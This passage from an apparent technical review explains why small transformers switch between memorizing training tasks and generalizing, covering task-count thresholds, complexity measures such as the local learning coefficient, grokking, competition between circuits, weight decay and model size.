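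The formula matches the results less well outside the conditions it was fitted to. The held-out combinations came from the same grid as the fitted ones, so they mostly test interpolation. For a harder test, the experimenters extended training to 2 million steps for 256 urns and 10 million for 512 to see when the networks would switch. The switching time rose faster than M, but the last two switches departed from the prediction because the networks moved toward memorizing more slowly than expected. So far, the formula also covers only predictions on the training tasks, not new ones.

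In three classification conditions, the complexity estimate failed. With few items, the networks were already close to the memorizing predictor, although the memorizing and generalizing predictors had similar losses and compressed sizes. For these networks, storing a few labels was evidently simpler than copying from the context. Wurgaft and colleagues restored the fit by multiplying the size of the generalizing program by five. This correction is arbitrary, and the need for it suggests that the length of a Python program is only a rough guide to what is simple for a transformer.

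### Memorizing above the threshold

According to the formula, more training always moves a network toward memorizing as long as the loss gap is positive. But Raventós and colleagues found that above their threshold, more training made a network more like ridge regression, the generalizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues argue that both can be true of the same run, because a network can move closer to the memorizing and generalizing predictors at the same time.

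For example, suppose ridge and the memorizing predictor are 0.4 apart, and a network is 0.5 from ridge and 0.6 from the memorizing predictor. After more training, it is 0.4 from ridge and 0.3 from the memorizing predictor. The network has moved closer to ridge, but its relative distance has risen from 0.375 to 0.625 because it is now closer to the memorizing predictor than to ridge. The experimenters found this pattern in regression networks trained on 256 and 512 tasks. The networks kept solving new tasks throughout the 100,000 steps and came closer to ridge, but they approached the memorizing predictor faster.

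The finding shows that growing memorization can go undetected if only distance to ridge is measured. It does not directly overturn the original threshold of about 23,000 tasks, found in a different network, because Wurgaft and colleagues trained on at most 4,096 tasks. They count a network as above the threshold if it still generalizes at the end of the run.

A rising relative distance also doesn't prove that every network would eventually memorize. At a constant learning rate, some of the curves leveled off before reaching 1, which is inconsistent with the formula. Lowering the learning rate during training brought networks closer to the predicted path, but only under some conditions. In linear regression, it worked when the learning rate had first risen over 500 steps, but not over 5,000.

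### Free energy and the local learning coefficient

Carroll and colleagues had reached a similar explanation of the detour through ridge from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same function. The theory gives each solution a free energy, and Bayesian inference favors the solution with the lowest. For N training sequences,

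free energy ≈ N × loss + LLC × log N

where LLC is the local learning coefficient, a measure of complexity. It describes how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weight settings around a solution shrinks as the tolerance for error gets smaller. If a loss equals w² near its minimum, the weights with a loss below ε fill an interval of length 2√ε. The volume shrinks as ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss equals w⁴, the volume shrinks as ε^(1/4) and the LLC is only 1/4, because larger changes in the weight do little harm.

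In an ordinary statistical model with d weights, the LLC is d/2. Neural networks usually have a lower LLC because many changes to their weights cancel out. For example, a network with two weights, u and v, that outputs uvx fits y = x perfectly whenever uv = 1. These solutions form a curve, and only movement away from it raises the loss, so the LLC is 1/2, as if the network had one weight.

In this theory, memorizing becomes preferable once N times its advantage in loss exceeds its extra LLC times log N. With a loss gap of 0.001 and an LLC gap of 10, this happens at about 117,000 sequences. Halving the loss gap and doubling the LLC gap raises the threshold to about 527,000 sequences, 4.5 times as many. The same changes multiplied the switching time by 16 in the earlier example, because each further step there added less evidence. Both theories predict a switch in the same direction, but the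 predicted timing can differ greatly.

Carroll and colleagues derive three patterns from the tradeoff. With few tasks, memorizing has both a lower loss and a lower LLC than ridge, so training should go straight to memorizing. With an intermediate number of tasks, memorizing still has a lower loss but a higher LLC, so training should approach ridge first. With many tasks, memorizing has only a slightly lower loss and a much higher LLC, so a run of ordinary length should end at ridge. They observed all three patterns in their networks.

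To check the explanation, they estimated the LLC of each network at the end of training. They moved the weights randomly near their final values and measured the average rise in loss, which is small when changing the weights in many directions barely affects the loss. The LLC of networks that had memorized rose with M and passed the value for ridge around the task counts at which the detours began. In networks trained on many tasks, it settled at the ridge value. These networks were trained without weight decay, so the preference for simplicity did not depend on an explicit penalty on the weights.

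The measurements support the explanation only in part. The LLC of the memorizing networks stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks, although the theory requires it to keep growing. Carroll and colleagues suspect that these networks only partly approximated the memorizing predictor. The random wandering had also not fully settled for some networks trained on few tasks, which are the ones that represent memorizing. At high M no network memorizes, so there is no memorizing solution to measure.

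Estimates made during training are harder to interpret. At some intermediate task counts, the LLC jumped at about the step when the network began to move away from the ridge solution, as expected if it was moving to a more complex one. At higher task counts, the jump was small or absent. The LLC of every network also fell late in training, even with unlimited tasks, so a change in complexity does not always mean that the network is switching between these two solutions.

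A more basic gap is that singular learning theory describes Bayesian inference with a growing number of samples, while the networks in the experiments learn by gradient descent. Carroll and colleagues regard the resemblance as a sign of a similar principle that nobody has yet worked out. The approximate formula also leaves out smaller terms, which could matter early in training.

### The parallel with grokking

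The simplicity argument for tasks has the same premises as the efficiency account of grokking.

A memorizing solution becomes more complex with each item it stores. For task-count thresholds, the items are rules, and complexity is the compressed size of the memorizing program, which grows with M. In grokking, the items are single answers, and complexity is the size of the weights. The evidence is stronger for grokking, where Varma and colleagues measured this growth in trained networks over the whole range they studied. For task-count thresholds, the growth is partly built into how Wurgaft and colleagues calculate complexity, and the LLC confirms it only up to 32 tasks.

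A solution that generalizes doesn't become more complex as the training set grows. The program for ridge regression is the same for 16 tasks and for 16,000, and networks trained on many tasks had nearly the same local learning coefficient (LLC). Networks that used the addition circuit needed weights of the same size at every n.

Memorizing is therefore simpler than generalizing when there is little to store, but more complex when there is a lot. Both lines of work found cases of memorization in the first situation. Networks memorized a few labels sooner than the compression estimate allowed, and ungrokking is the equivalent case for modular addition.

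In grokking, both solutions fit the training examples, so the preferred solution changes at n_crit, where memorizing becomes the more complex of the two. When the number of tasks varies instead, memorizing also fits better, so the simpler solution can still lose. Carroll and colleagues' memorizing networks were already more complex than ridge when M was below 32, yet networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended up memorizing. The threshold in M depends on how long the advantage in fit has accumulated during training, while the efficiency account places n_crit at the same value however long training lasts.

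The two sides also measure simplicity differently, one by the size of the weights and the other by the LLC. In the network that outputs uvx, weight decay shrinks the weights along the curve uv = 1 without changing the function or the LLC of 1/2. Training can therefore favor small weights without favoring a low LLC, and evidence for one preference does not automatically support the other.

### The opposite order in time

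The parallel does not extend to the order in which networks learn the solutions. At intermediate M, networks approach the simple solution first and end with the complex one, whereas grokking networks memorize first and reach the simpler solution last.

Measurements of complexity confirm the reversal. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) estimated a trained network's complexity from how far it can be compressed without losing much accuracy. Complexity rose while networks memorized and fell when they began to generalize. Without regularization, the networks stayed complex and kept memorizing. This measure resembles the compression estimate that Wurgaft and colleagues used, but it applies to the trained network rather than to an idealized program.

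Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, found the same pattern with the LLC. They trained two-layer networks to add numbers mod 53, using 100 random seeds, and estimated the LLC using only training data. After training accuracy reached its maximum, the average LLC climbed to a peak, then fell as accuracy on held-out pairs improved.

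Their theory supports the ranking of the two solutions less clearly than their measurements do. For a network with K hidden units that adds mod p, they calculate an LLC of at most pK/2 for memorizing and a reference value of K(3p − 1)/2 for generalizing. With the experiment's values of p = 53 and K = 1,024, these are about 27,000 and 81,000, which would make generalizing the more complex solution. The two values are not quite comparable, because the memorizing formula holds the first layer's weights fixed and counts only the second layer's. Cullen and colleagues also note that the generalizing value falls if the solution effectively uses fewer hidden units, though it would have to use fewer than about a third of them to fall below the memorizing limit.

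Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their tradeoff explains only transitions that raise complexity, so it does not cover grokking. They suggest that the smaller terms in the free energy could account for a fall in complexity.

### Equal fits and repeated data

The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues fails on grokking for a simple reason. Once a network has memorized its training set, both solutions have a training loss close to zero, so ΔL is close to zero as well. The evidence term then vanishes at every t, leaving

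η ≈ −ΔK^β

with the complexities now depending on n and not on M. If the complexity term is 10, the probability of memorizing is 0.005 percent at step 100 and still 0.005 percent at step 100,000. Above n_crit, the formula thus predicts generalization from the start, with no delay. Below n_crit, it predicts permanent memorizing. It can say which solution should win, but nothing about a change from one to the other.

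Even a sizable loss gap would not justify using t to measure evidence in a typical grokking experiment, because the same examples are repeated. In the task experiments, new sequences keep adding information about which predictor is right. In the grokking experiment by Nanda and colleagues, 10,000 steps amounted to about 38 million presentations of 3,831 facts. A Bayesian learner would have absorbed all of these facts in one pass, and further passes would not change its beliefs.

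Cullen and colleagues warn against this confusion in singular learning theory too. The free-energy formula describes what happens as the number of samples grows, but in grokking that number stays fixed. They use the LLC only to decide which of two solutions is preferable, and attribute the timing of the switch to the training dynamics. Training with random batches can approximate sampling from a Bayesian distribution, so the ranking has some relevance to real networks, but they do not derive the delay from it.

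Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether free energy can predict the delay between memorizing and generalizing. In chemistry, the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on its activation energy. By analogy, Lakkapragada hypothesized that the delay depends exponentially on how much the free energy changes. Of 500 networks trained on 40 percent of the addition table mod 53, 168 grokked. Their delays followed the predicted direction, but R² was low, so the change in free energy explained little of the variation. A second test, on very small networks that pass through several transitions, was inconclusive because the direction of the trend depended on how Lakkapragada detected the transitions.

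The chemical analogy may explain the weak result. Reaction rates depend on the height of the barrier between two states, but the experiment measured only the difference between the states. Lakkapragada lists how to estimate the barrier as an open problem.

### Simplicity as a steady pressure

Theories of the period after memorization explain the preference for simplicity differently. Musat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, proved that in the limit of very small learning rates and very weak weight decay, gradient descent then minimizes the size of the weights while keeping training loss at zero. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) likewise attributes all of the later change to weight decay and other biases of the optimizer. In these theories, as in the theorem of Boursier and colleagues, the delay depends on how strongly training favors small weights. In the formula for tasks, the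 switching time depends on how much better one solution fits the data, not on the strength of weight decay.

The equation for tasks can also describe grokking if its two terms change roles. Suppose the starting term describes how easily training reaches each solution and favors memorizing by 10, while the accumulating term describes the pressure toward smaller weights and favors generalizing by 0.1 × √t after t steps. The log-odds of memorizing are then 10 − 0.1 × √t, so the network memorizes first and switches to generalizing at step 10,000. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example, but there simplicity was the initial advantage that new data gradually overcame, whereas here the steady pressure toward simplicity overcomes an initial advantage for memorizing.

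*Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (2023) proposed a mechanism for grokking based on the trade-off between fit and simplicity. In this account, training easily finds complex solutions with low error, while simple ones with low error are hard to reach from ordinary starting weights. If a path connects the two without raising the loss, regularization slowly moves the model along it toward the simple solution. The paper does not claim that this is the only route to grokking.

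When the roles are reversed, an explanation must also account for how easily a network reaches each solution, and a preference for simplicity cannot do that. Wurgaft and colleagues could largely ignore this problem because, after a short initial period, their networks behaved like a mixture of the two predictors. They left that period out of their analysis, since the formula would otherwise imply that an untrained network already generalizes. In grokking, building the generalizing circuit can take up a large part of the delay. The simulation with two lookup tables showed that the order of events depends on a difference in learning speed as well as on simplicity.

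## The race between circuits and the limits of storage

Differences in learning speed can produce a task-count threshold without any preference for simplicity. Memorizing takes longer when there is more to store, while a circuit that works out tasks from the context may take the same time to form however many tasks there are. With enough tasks, the in-context circuit forms first, and the network generalizes even though it has room to memorize everything. The main alternative explanation is that the network runs out of room to memorize the tasks. Experiments on small transformers support both explanations, but at very different numbers of tasks.

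### A model with two separate parts

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) test the two explanations on a task simple enough to analyze mathematically. They draw M items, each a random vector of 63 numbers, and give each item a random label, +1 or −1. A training sequence contains L = 100 of these items with their labels, then a copy of one of the 100 without its label. The network has to supply the missing label. It can recall the label from its weights, or find the matching item in the context and copy its label.

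M is the number of item–label pairs in this experiment. The pairs are not grouped into larger tasks, so the number of tasks equals the number of examples.

Two tests distinguish the strategies. A sequence of new items can be solved only by copying, and a sequence whose last item has no match in the context can be solved only by recall. The model was a transformer with one attention layer followed by a small feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. It learned only to recall when there were far fewer than 10,000 pairs, and only to copy when there were far more.

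To explain the change, Nguyen and Reddy assume that the two parts of the network work independently and that their scores add:

score = z_mem + z_context

The feed-forward part receives only the last item and produces z_mem. The attention part compares the last item with the items in the context and produces z_context. Two numbers describe the attention part. β is how strongly attention favors a matching item, and w is how much the label found there counts toward the answer. If one item matches and the others are unrelated, the share of attention that goes to the match is

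e^β / (e^β + L − 1)

For L = 100, this share is 1 percent at β = 0, 50 percent at β = 4.6 and 92 percent at β = 7. Both β and w start near zero, so the attention part contributes almost nothing at first.

### Why copying starts slowly

Early in training, gradient descent changes the two numbers at these rates:

dw/dt = (c/L)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c/L) w e^β

Here c is the average probability that the memorizing part gives to the wrong label, and c₂ is a number between 0 and 1. Growth is slow because of the factor 1/L, which reflects how thinly attention is spread at the start, and β barely moves while w is near zero. Once β and w have both grown a little, each speeds up the other's growth, so the ability to copy appears abruptly after a long delay.

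The factor c connects the two parts. It starts at ½, when the memorizing part is no better than chance, and falls toward 0 as that part learns the labels. Errors drive learning, so once the memorizing part gives the right answers, the attention part has little to learn from. The two parts therefore compete even though their scores add. At first the competition slows only the attention part, which contributes too little to slow memorizing.

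These equations give the time at which copying emerges. While w is small, the term c₂w is negligible, and dividing the first equation by the second gives dw/dβ = 1/w. If w starts at 0 and β at β₀, then w = √(2(β − β₀)). Substituting this into the second equation and integrating until β is very large gives

L√(2π) e^(−β₀) = 2∫c dt

The left side is the time that copying takes to emerge if the network memorizes nothing. For L = 100 and β₀ = 0, it is about 251 units. The right side acts as a clock for the attention part. It runs at normal speed while the memorizing part guesses, slows down as that part improves, and stops once memorizing is complete. Let T_mem be the reading at which it stops. Copying emerges only if

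L√(2π) e^(−β₀) < T_mem

Suppose the memorizing error falls exponentially, with c = ½e^(−t/T). The clock then stops at T. If T = 200, the clock never reaches 251, and the network never learns to copy. If T = 300, copying emerges at about t = 540. If T = 1,000, memorizing barely delays copying, which emerges at about t = 290.

### The predicted threshold

The remaining step is to find how T_mem grows with the number of pairs. No existing theory predicted this, so Nguyen and Reddy measured it by training the feed-forward part alone on 500 to 50,000 pairs. They found that T_mem is proportional to M^ν, with ν about 0.7. Doubling the number of pairs thus lengthens memorizing by a factor of about 1.6. At the threshold M*, copying and memorizing take equally long, so

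L ∝ (M*)^ν, which gives M* ∝ L^(1/ν)

The predicted threshold grows as the context length raised to the power 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Training the full transformer with different context lengths gave an exponent of 1.41, so doubling the context length multiplies the threshold by about 2.7.

This is strong evidence for the race, because the exponent came from networks without attention or context, and the experimenters did not adjust it to match the thresholds. A storage limit would not obviously depend on L, since the number of labels to store is the same at every context length. The feed-forward part could also memorize about 10,000 pairs almost perfectly on its own, so lack of room did not force the transformer to copy at its threshold. However, the theory predicts only how the threshold changes with L, not its value.

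Storage can still matter in this model. If the network cannot memorize all its pairs, some error always remains, so the network keeps learning and copying eventually emerges. Data in which a few items are common and most are rare can have the same effect even in a network with ample storage, because the rare items keep producing errors.

### Split outcomes near the threshold

The starting value β₀ appears in an exponent, so small random differences between networks have large effects. With L = 100, a network that starts at β₀ = 0.2 needs about 205 units of time to learn to copy, and one that starts at −0.2 needs about 306. If learning stops at 250, only the network that started at 0.2 learns to copy.

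Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks at M = 9,666 that differed only in their random seeds. The networks either learned to copy fairly early or did not learn within about 450,000 steps, with few cases in between. Kirsch and colleagues had seen a similar split near the threshold in their image experiments. Near M*, then, the number of pairs determines only how likely a network is to generalize.

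Chance imbalances in the labels also affect whether networks learn copying. A context of 100 random labels rarely contains exactly 50 of each, and the last item is a copy of one of the 100, so it is slightly more likely to have the majority label. A network can exploit this without matching any items. This makes w positive, which makes β grow. When the experimenters forced every context to contain 50 labels of each kind, many more networks failed to learn copying, and the threshold rose greatly. The number of labels to store had not changed, so this result again fits a race better than a storage limit.

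### Circuits that share parts

The assumption of independent parts also implies that, after a network has learned to copy, its loss on the recall test should be about −½ log(loss on the copying test). A copying loss of 0.01 would correspond to a recall loss of 2.3. A network that relies on copying has nothing to copy in the recall test, so it picks up the label of an unrelated item. That label is wrong half the time, and the network makes these mistakes more confidently as its copying gets stronger. The losses Nguyen and Reddy measured followed this relation closely.

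Other transformers combine copying from the context with recall from training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer networks on 12,800 handwritten characters, with two labeled drawings in each context. The networks first learned to copy labels from the context, then shifted to a hybrid strategy in which they recalled a character's label from training, but only if that label also appeared in the context.

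Copying and the hybrid used nearly the same second layer. The change took place in the first layer, where attention moved from the previous position to the current one. To check this, the experimenters inserted the final second layer into the network at earlier stages of training. The network's behavior hardly changed, except at the very beginning of training.

The two strategies can help each other because they share a layer. Networks struggled to learn from data that only copying could solve, but they learned quickly when the experimenters gave them the second layer of a network that had ended up with the hybrid. Copying can emerge more easily when a rival strategy is also available, which is impossible in a model with independent parts. The strategies were still in a race, however, since copying did not emerge once a network had fully learned the hybrid, even on data that normally produce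 it.

Wurgaft and colleagues found transient generalization in one-layer transformers that predict balls drawn from urns. These networks never form the attention circuit that does the copying in the character experiments, so an explanation of fading that depends on that circuit cannot cover them. A race could still explain the fading, because it only requires two solutions that develop at different speeds.

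### The race within a single task

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, applied the same idea to grokking. They trained small transformers on half of a modular division table and measured two times for each network. The generalizing time is how long the network takes to reach 99 percent accuracy on held-out pairs. The memorizing time is how long a network of the same size takes to fit an equal number of random answers.

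When the generalizing time was shorter, networks generalized without a delay. This happened even in networks with more than enough capacity to store the table, so spare capacity alone does not produce grokking. When the memorizing time was shorter, networks fitted their training data first and grokked. The change came near where the two times were equal, though with a systematic offset. One possible source of error is that a network can also memorize during the run that measures its generalizing time.

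A race of this kind requires memorizing to slow down as the training data grow. In *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, Lee and No (2026) directly measured whether it does. They trained transformers to produce the table of scores that a standard method for aligning DNA sequences calculates from two short strings. They added four random bits to each answer, which the network had to memorize because no rule predicts them.

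With small training sets, the networks learned the tables and the random bits at a similar pace and failed on new strings. With larger sets, memorizing the bits took longer, and the networks learned the much longer tables first. Early on, training accuracy on the tables was roughly the accuracy on new strings plus the accuracy on the random bits. This suggests the networks were learning the rule and memorizing answers at the same time.

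The race account also assumes that extra data do not slow the generalizing solution, but the evidence for this is mixed. On the alignment tables, networks generalized more slowly as the training set grew beyond an intermediate size. On three-digit multiplication, the time to generalize leveled off instead. So and colleagues suggest that small samples contain accidental regularities that make some rules easier to find, and that these regularities weaken as the sample grows. They tested this on a row of cells where each cell's next state depends on its own state and its two neighbors' states. Adding such regularities to the training data sped up generalization, even though the test data stayed the same. The uneven label counts in the copying experiment had a similar effect.

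### The lower threshold for Markov chains

Gibson and colleagues reported the two boundaries in M for transformers trained on Markov chains, which are random sequences where the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. A simple weather model in which rain follows rain 70 percent of the time is a Markov chain. Each of the M chains has ten states and its own random table of 100 transition probabilities. A two-layer transformer sees part of a sequence and predicts the next state.

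All the networks first predicted from the overall frequencies of the states in the context. Networks trained on fewer than about 94 chains then learned to recognize the chain and use its stored probabilities. Networks trained on more chains abruptly began to count which state tends to follow which, a method that also works on new chains. Of 64 networks trained on 94 chains, some began counting and others did not, with few intermediate cases.

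The generalizing networks use a circuit called an induction head. The first attention layer attaches a record of the previous state to each state. The second layer finds the records that match the current state and reads the states they are attached to. If the sequence so far is A, C, A, C, B, A, the current state is A and both earlier occurrences of A were followed by C, so the circuit predicts C.

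The memorizing circuit instead averages information about neighboring states over the whole sequence into a summary called a task vector. A later layer combines this vector with the current state to produce the stored probabilities. The experimenters confirmed this by taking the task vector from one chain's sequence and inserting it while the network processed a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted according to the first chain.

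To explain why a small lead can decide the outcome, Gibson and colleagues treat the network's prediction as a weighted average of two circuits:

prediction = θ × (prediction of a) + (1 − θ) × (prediction of b)

Training raises θ when circuit a predicts the next state better than circuit b. The learning signal that reaches b is proportional to 1 − θ, so at θ = 0.95 it is a twentieth of its full strength. A circuit that is slightly ahead early can therefore stop the other from developing, even if the other would have become more accurate.

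They tested this explanation by changing the speed of each circuit. When they slowed the learning of attention to the previous state, which the induction head needs, to a tenth of its normal speed, the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorizing faster by telling the network which chain each sequence came from, the threshold rose about tenfold. In separate checks, each change affected the speed of its target circuit and had little effect on the other.

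Slowing the induction head is the cleaner test because it changes how the network learns but not what it can compute or store. Supplying the chain's identity also adds 64 parameters per chain, so some of the tenfold increase could come from extra storage.

The induction head formed after about the same number of steps regardless of the number of chains, as the race account requires. Gibson and colleagues analyzed a simplified transformer to find out what determines this time. As in the copying experiment, the circuit starts to form because of weak regularities that have little to do with its eventual function. For example, a random chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the state it was in two steps earlier, which encourages attention to the previous state. When the experimenters removed this regularity, that attention grew with the square of time instead of linearly, which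 made it much slower to start.

The simplified model predicts that the formation time grows as L/log L, and simple transformers followed this prediction. With a more common optimizer or a different position encoding, the dependence on L changed or disappeared. The race may therefore be general, but formulas for the point at which its outcome changes depend on the details of training.

### The upper threshold

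At intermediate values of M above 94 chains, the networks built the induction head but later switched to memorizing, which gives a lower training loss. The experimenters measured the time from the appearance of the induction head until the training loss fell below the lowest value that any generalizing predictor could achieve. The network can reach such a loss only by memorizing.

The wait grew more and more steeply with M. Apart from a linear offset, it fitted the formula

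wait ∝ (7,000 − M)^(−2)

According to this formula, going from 3,500 to 5,250 chains makes the wait four times as long, because it halves the distance to 7,000. At 6,650 chains, the wait is 100 times as long as at 3,500. At 7,000 it becomes infinite, so a network with more chains would never switch to memorizing.

The figure of 7,000 comes entirely from extrapolating the fitted curve, because no experiment can observe an infinite wait. Gibson and colleagues therefore made a second estimate. For each M, they counted the chains on which a network clearly beat the generalizing predictor, and estimated what this count would be with unlimited training. Above about 256 chains, networks memorized only some of their chains, and the share kept falling as M grew. A straight line through the results reaches zero at about 5,000 chains.

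The two estimates roughly agree, but both extrapolate from finite runs with four random seeds at each M. A wait that grows very quickly but stays finite might look much the same over the measured range. The log-odds formula of Wurgaft and colleagues implies such a wait, since it predicts a switch to memorizing at every finite M.

The best evidence for a true limit comes from experiments that change the network's capacity. Gibson and colleagues built a reduced version of the memorizing circuit and found the number of chains at which it could no longer beat the generalizing predictor. Enlarging the task vector raised this number roughly exponentially. Removing one hidden layer from the part that turns task vectors into probabilities lowered it tenfold. Adding a layer to the part that recognizes pairs of states made almost no difference. They conclude that the main difficulty is retrieving the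 right probabilities, more than recognizing the chain.

If they are right, generalization becomes permanent only when the number of tasks exceeds what the network can store and retrieve. A network with more capacity would have a higher upper threshold, so a number of tasks that a smaller-capacity network could never memorize would only delay its memorization.

This makes thresholds from other experiments harder to interpret. If an experimenter trains on between 94 and 7,000 chains for a fixed time, the boundary they find may depend only on when they stopped. The regression threshold that Carroll and colleagues found could be such a boundary. Raventós and colleagues looked at which way the network was still changing, which is a better test of whether a threshold is permanent. But a network that is still approaching the generalizing solution may turn back later, as some of their smaller networks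 did.

### Two effects of weight decay

In grokking, weight decay removes memorized answers and helps a general solution take over. In the copying experiment, it can instead weaken the general solution, which is copying. Nguyen and Reddy found that copying faded when they penalized the attention weights more heavily than the feed-forward weights.

Their model explains how this happens. Once a network can copy, few errors remain, and memorizing slows by a factor of about e^w. It does not stop, however. If λ_w is the strength of the penalty on w, then w settles where

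w e^w = c₃ / λ_w

Here c₃ measures how much the memorizing part still has to learn, starting near 1 and shrinking as that part improves. With λ_w = 0.001, w is about 5.2 when c₃ = 1, so memorizing runs about 190 times more slowly than it would without copying. w falls to 1.7 when c₃ = 0.01 and to 0.09 when c₃ = 0.0001. Copying becomes less useful as memorizing improves, and the penalty gradually removes it. In the transformer, a stronger penalty on the attention layer made copying fade sooner, and a very strong one kept it from developing.

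The effect of weight decay therefore depends on which weights it penalizes. Suppose a copying circuit requires attention weights whose squares sum to 10, and a recall circuit requires feed-forward weights whose squares sum to 40. With λ = 0.01 everywhere, the penalty is 0.05 for copying and 0.2 for recall, which favors copying. If λ is ten times as large in the attention layers, the penalty for copying rises to 0.5, which favors recall.

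This fits the 2023 results of Singh and colleagues, in which moderate weight decay on the whole network preserved copying but weight decay on the attention layers alone did not. Varma and colleagues suggested that their efficiency account of grokking also explains these results. They regard copying as a generalizing algorithm, which weight decay should favor whenever the training set is large enough. The smaller decline that Singh and colleagues saw with more characters also fits this account. But Varma and colleagues offered it as a hypothesis and tested it only on grokking. To confirm it, researchers would need to measure how large each circuit's weights must be to produce a given score, as Varma and colleagues did for modular addition.

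Weight decay also cannot be the only reason that copying fades. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, copying lasts forever without a penalty on w, yet Singh and colleagues saw it fade in networks trained without weight decay. They proposed that attention never focuses completely on the matching item, which leaves copying with a small error that recall can avoid. The 2025 experiments support a version of this idea. The context normally contained a different drawing of the character that the network had to label. When Singh and colleagues used the identical drawing, which is easier to match, copying no longer faded. A general solution can thus fade because of a penalty on its weights or because the alternative fits the training data slightly better.

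The timing of weight decay also matters. *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026) tested transformers on data from outside the training distribution and reports an accuracy of 15 percent without weight decay, no better than chance, and 91 percent with weight decay throughout the 20,000 steps of training. Applying the same total amount during only the first 5,000 steps again gave 15 percent. Applying it during any 5,000 steps that began between step 2,500 and step 12,500 worked about as well as applying it throughout. Early weight decay may fail because it ends before the network has formed a general solution for it to favor.

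### Which solution comes first and which one lasts

Nguyen and Reddy's equations also suggest how a race can end in grokking. If the memorizing part finishes first and leaves no error, the clock for the attention part stops and copying never emerges. But weight decay on the memorizing part keeps its answers from becoming perfectly confident, so c stays slightly above zero. If memorizing leaves copying 50 units short and c then settles at 0.005 instead of 0, the clock runs at 1 percent of its normal speed and copying emerges after another 5,000 units of time. The penalty on the attention part must also be weak enough for w and β to keep growing. This account is inferred from the equations, and Nguyen and Reddy did not test it.

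Learning speed therefore determines which solution forms first, while the training loss, the weight penalty and the network's capacity determine which one training eventually favors. Transient generalization reverses the conditions for grokking, because the generalizing circuit forms sooner but memorizing achieves a lower total loss.

Changing one quantity can move a network from one outcome to another. For example, a network trained on most of the modular addition table generalizes immediately instead of grokking. A network can also stay for a very long time at a solution that training does not favor, if the better one receives almost no learning signal. Double descent does not fit this scheme, because learning speed does not cause the peak in linear regression.

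| | Training favors memorizing in the end | Training favors generalizing in the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Memorizing forms first** | Lasting memorization: fewer than about 94 Markov chains, or modular addition with n well below n_crit | Grokking: modular addition with n above n_crit and weight decay |
| **Generalizing forms first** | Transient generalization: between about 94 and 7,000 Markov chains | Immediate generalization: more than about 7,000 Markov chains, or modular division in networks that generalize faster than they memorize |

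## Evidence from model size and from diffusion models

If networks generalize permanently only when they run out of room to store their tasks, a larger network should need more tasks before it generalizes. Regression experiments mostly support this, but in modular addition, larger networks have generalized from fewer examples. Experimenters also vary the number of examples in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, as they do in grokking. These models generalize first and memorize later, the reverse of the order in grokking.

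### Larger networks need more tasks

Raventós and colleagues compared two transformers on eight-dimensional regression. The small one had 4 layers and a width of 64 (the count of numbers representing each position in the sequence), and the base one had 8 layers and a width of 128. The threshold, above which extra data made a network's predictions more like those of ridge regression, was about 2^11.5 tasks (2,900) for the small network and 2^14.5 (23,000) for the base one, eight times as many.

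A transformer of this design has roughly 12 × layers × width² weights, or 197,000 for the small network and 1.57 million for the base one. The base network also has eight times as many weights, so each network had about 68 weights per task at its threshold, as a simple storage limit would predict. But this pattern does not hold when only the width changes. Widening the small network or adding layers to it raised its threshold, while widening the base network had no effect. Raventós and colleagues suggest that the threshold depends on capacity only in small networks.

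They also tested whether small networks trained on more tasks than the threshold had found the same kind of solution as networks trained on unlimited tasks. They averaged the weights of one network of each kind and measured the averaged network's training loss. Above about 2^13 tasks, the averaged network did almost as well as the two originals. With fewer tasks it did much worse, which suggests that the originals had found different solutions.

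Wurgaft and colleagues found that transformers with wider feed-forward layers kept memorizing at larger task counts M. In their formula, the exponent β on complexity decays exponentially with width. For a table of tasks that takes about a million bits, the complexity term is 64 when β is 0.3 but only 32 when β is 0.25. If α is 0.5, halving this term means the model switches to memorizing after a quarter of the training.

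The experimenters fitted β to the networks' behavior, so this trend describes the effect of width but does not explain it. Wider networks may also simply memorize faster, which would move the boundary in runs of a fixed length. This objection applies less to the small network of Raventós and colleagues, because its threshold stayed the same when the training data grew eightfold.

### Larger networks grok from less data

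*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* reports experiments on one-layer transformers trained on addition mod 113 with weight decay. The widths ranged from 32 to 64 and the training sets from 2,000 to 4,000 pairs, with 11 random seeds for each combination. All the networks quickly memorized their training pairs. Networks of width 64 then reached nearly perfect accuracy on held-out pairs with 3,000 training pairs, while those of width 32 needed 4,000.

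The experimenters measured storage capacity separately by giving all 12,769 pairs random answers, and larger networks memorized more of them. Yet larger networks need fewer examples before they stop relying on storage, which is the opposite of what we would expect if a storage limit caused the switch.

The two trends imply a double-descent curve over model size when training data are scarce. A very small network cannot store all its examples, so it can lower its training loss further by learning part of the rule. A medium-sized network can store all its examples, but its critical dataset size, n_crit, is larger than its training set, so it keeps memorizing. In a larger network, n_crit falls below the size of the training set and the network generalizes.

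| Task and training pairs | Accuracy on held-out pairs as width increases |
|---|---|
| Addition, 2,600 pairs | Rises, drops to zero at widths of about 24 to 40, then rises again |
| Addition, 3,000 pairs | Dips at widths of about 28 to 36 |
| Addition, 4,000 or 5,000 pairs | Rises without a dip |
| (a + b)² mod 113, 3,000 pairs | Drops to zero at width 24, then recovers |

The last row tests the prediction that a harder rule raises n_crit. If it does, 3,000 pairs should produce a deeper dip than they do for addition, and they did. All the labels in these experiments are correct, so label noise cannot cause the dip. Competition between circuits can therefore produce double descent over model size. It is not the only cause, since the peak also occurs in linear regression and in networks trained on random labels.

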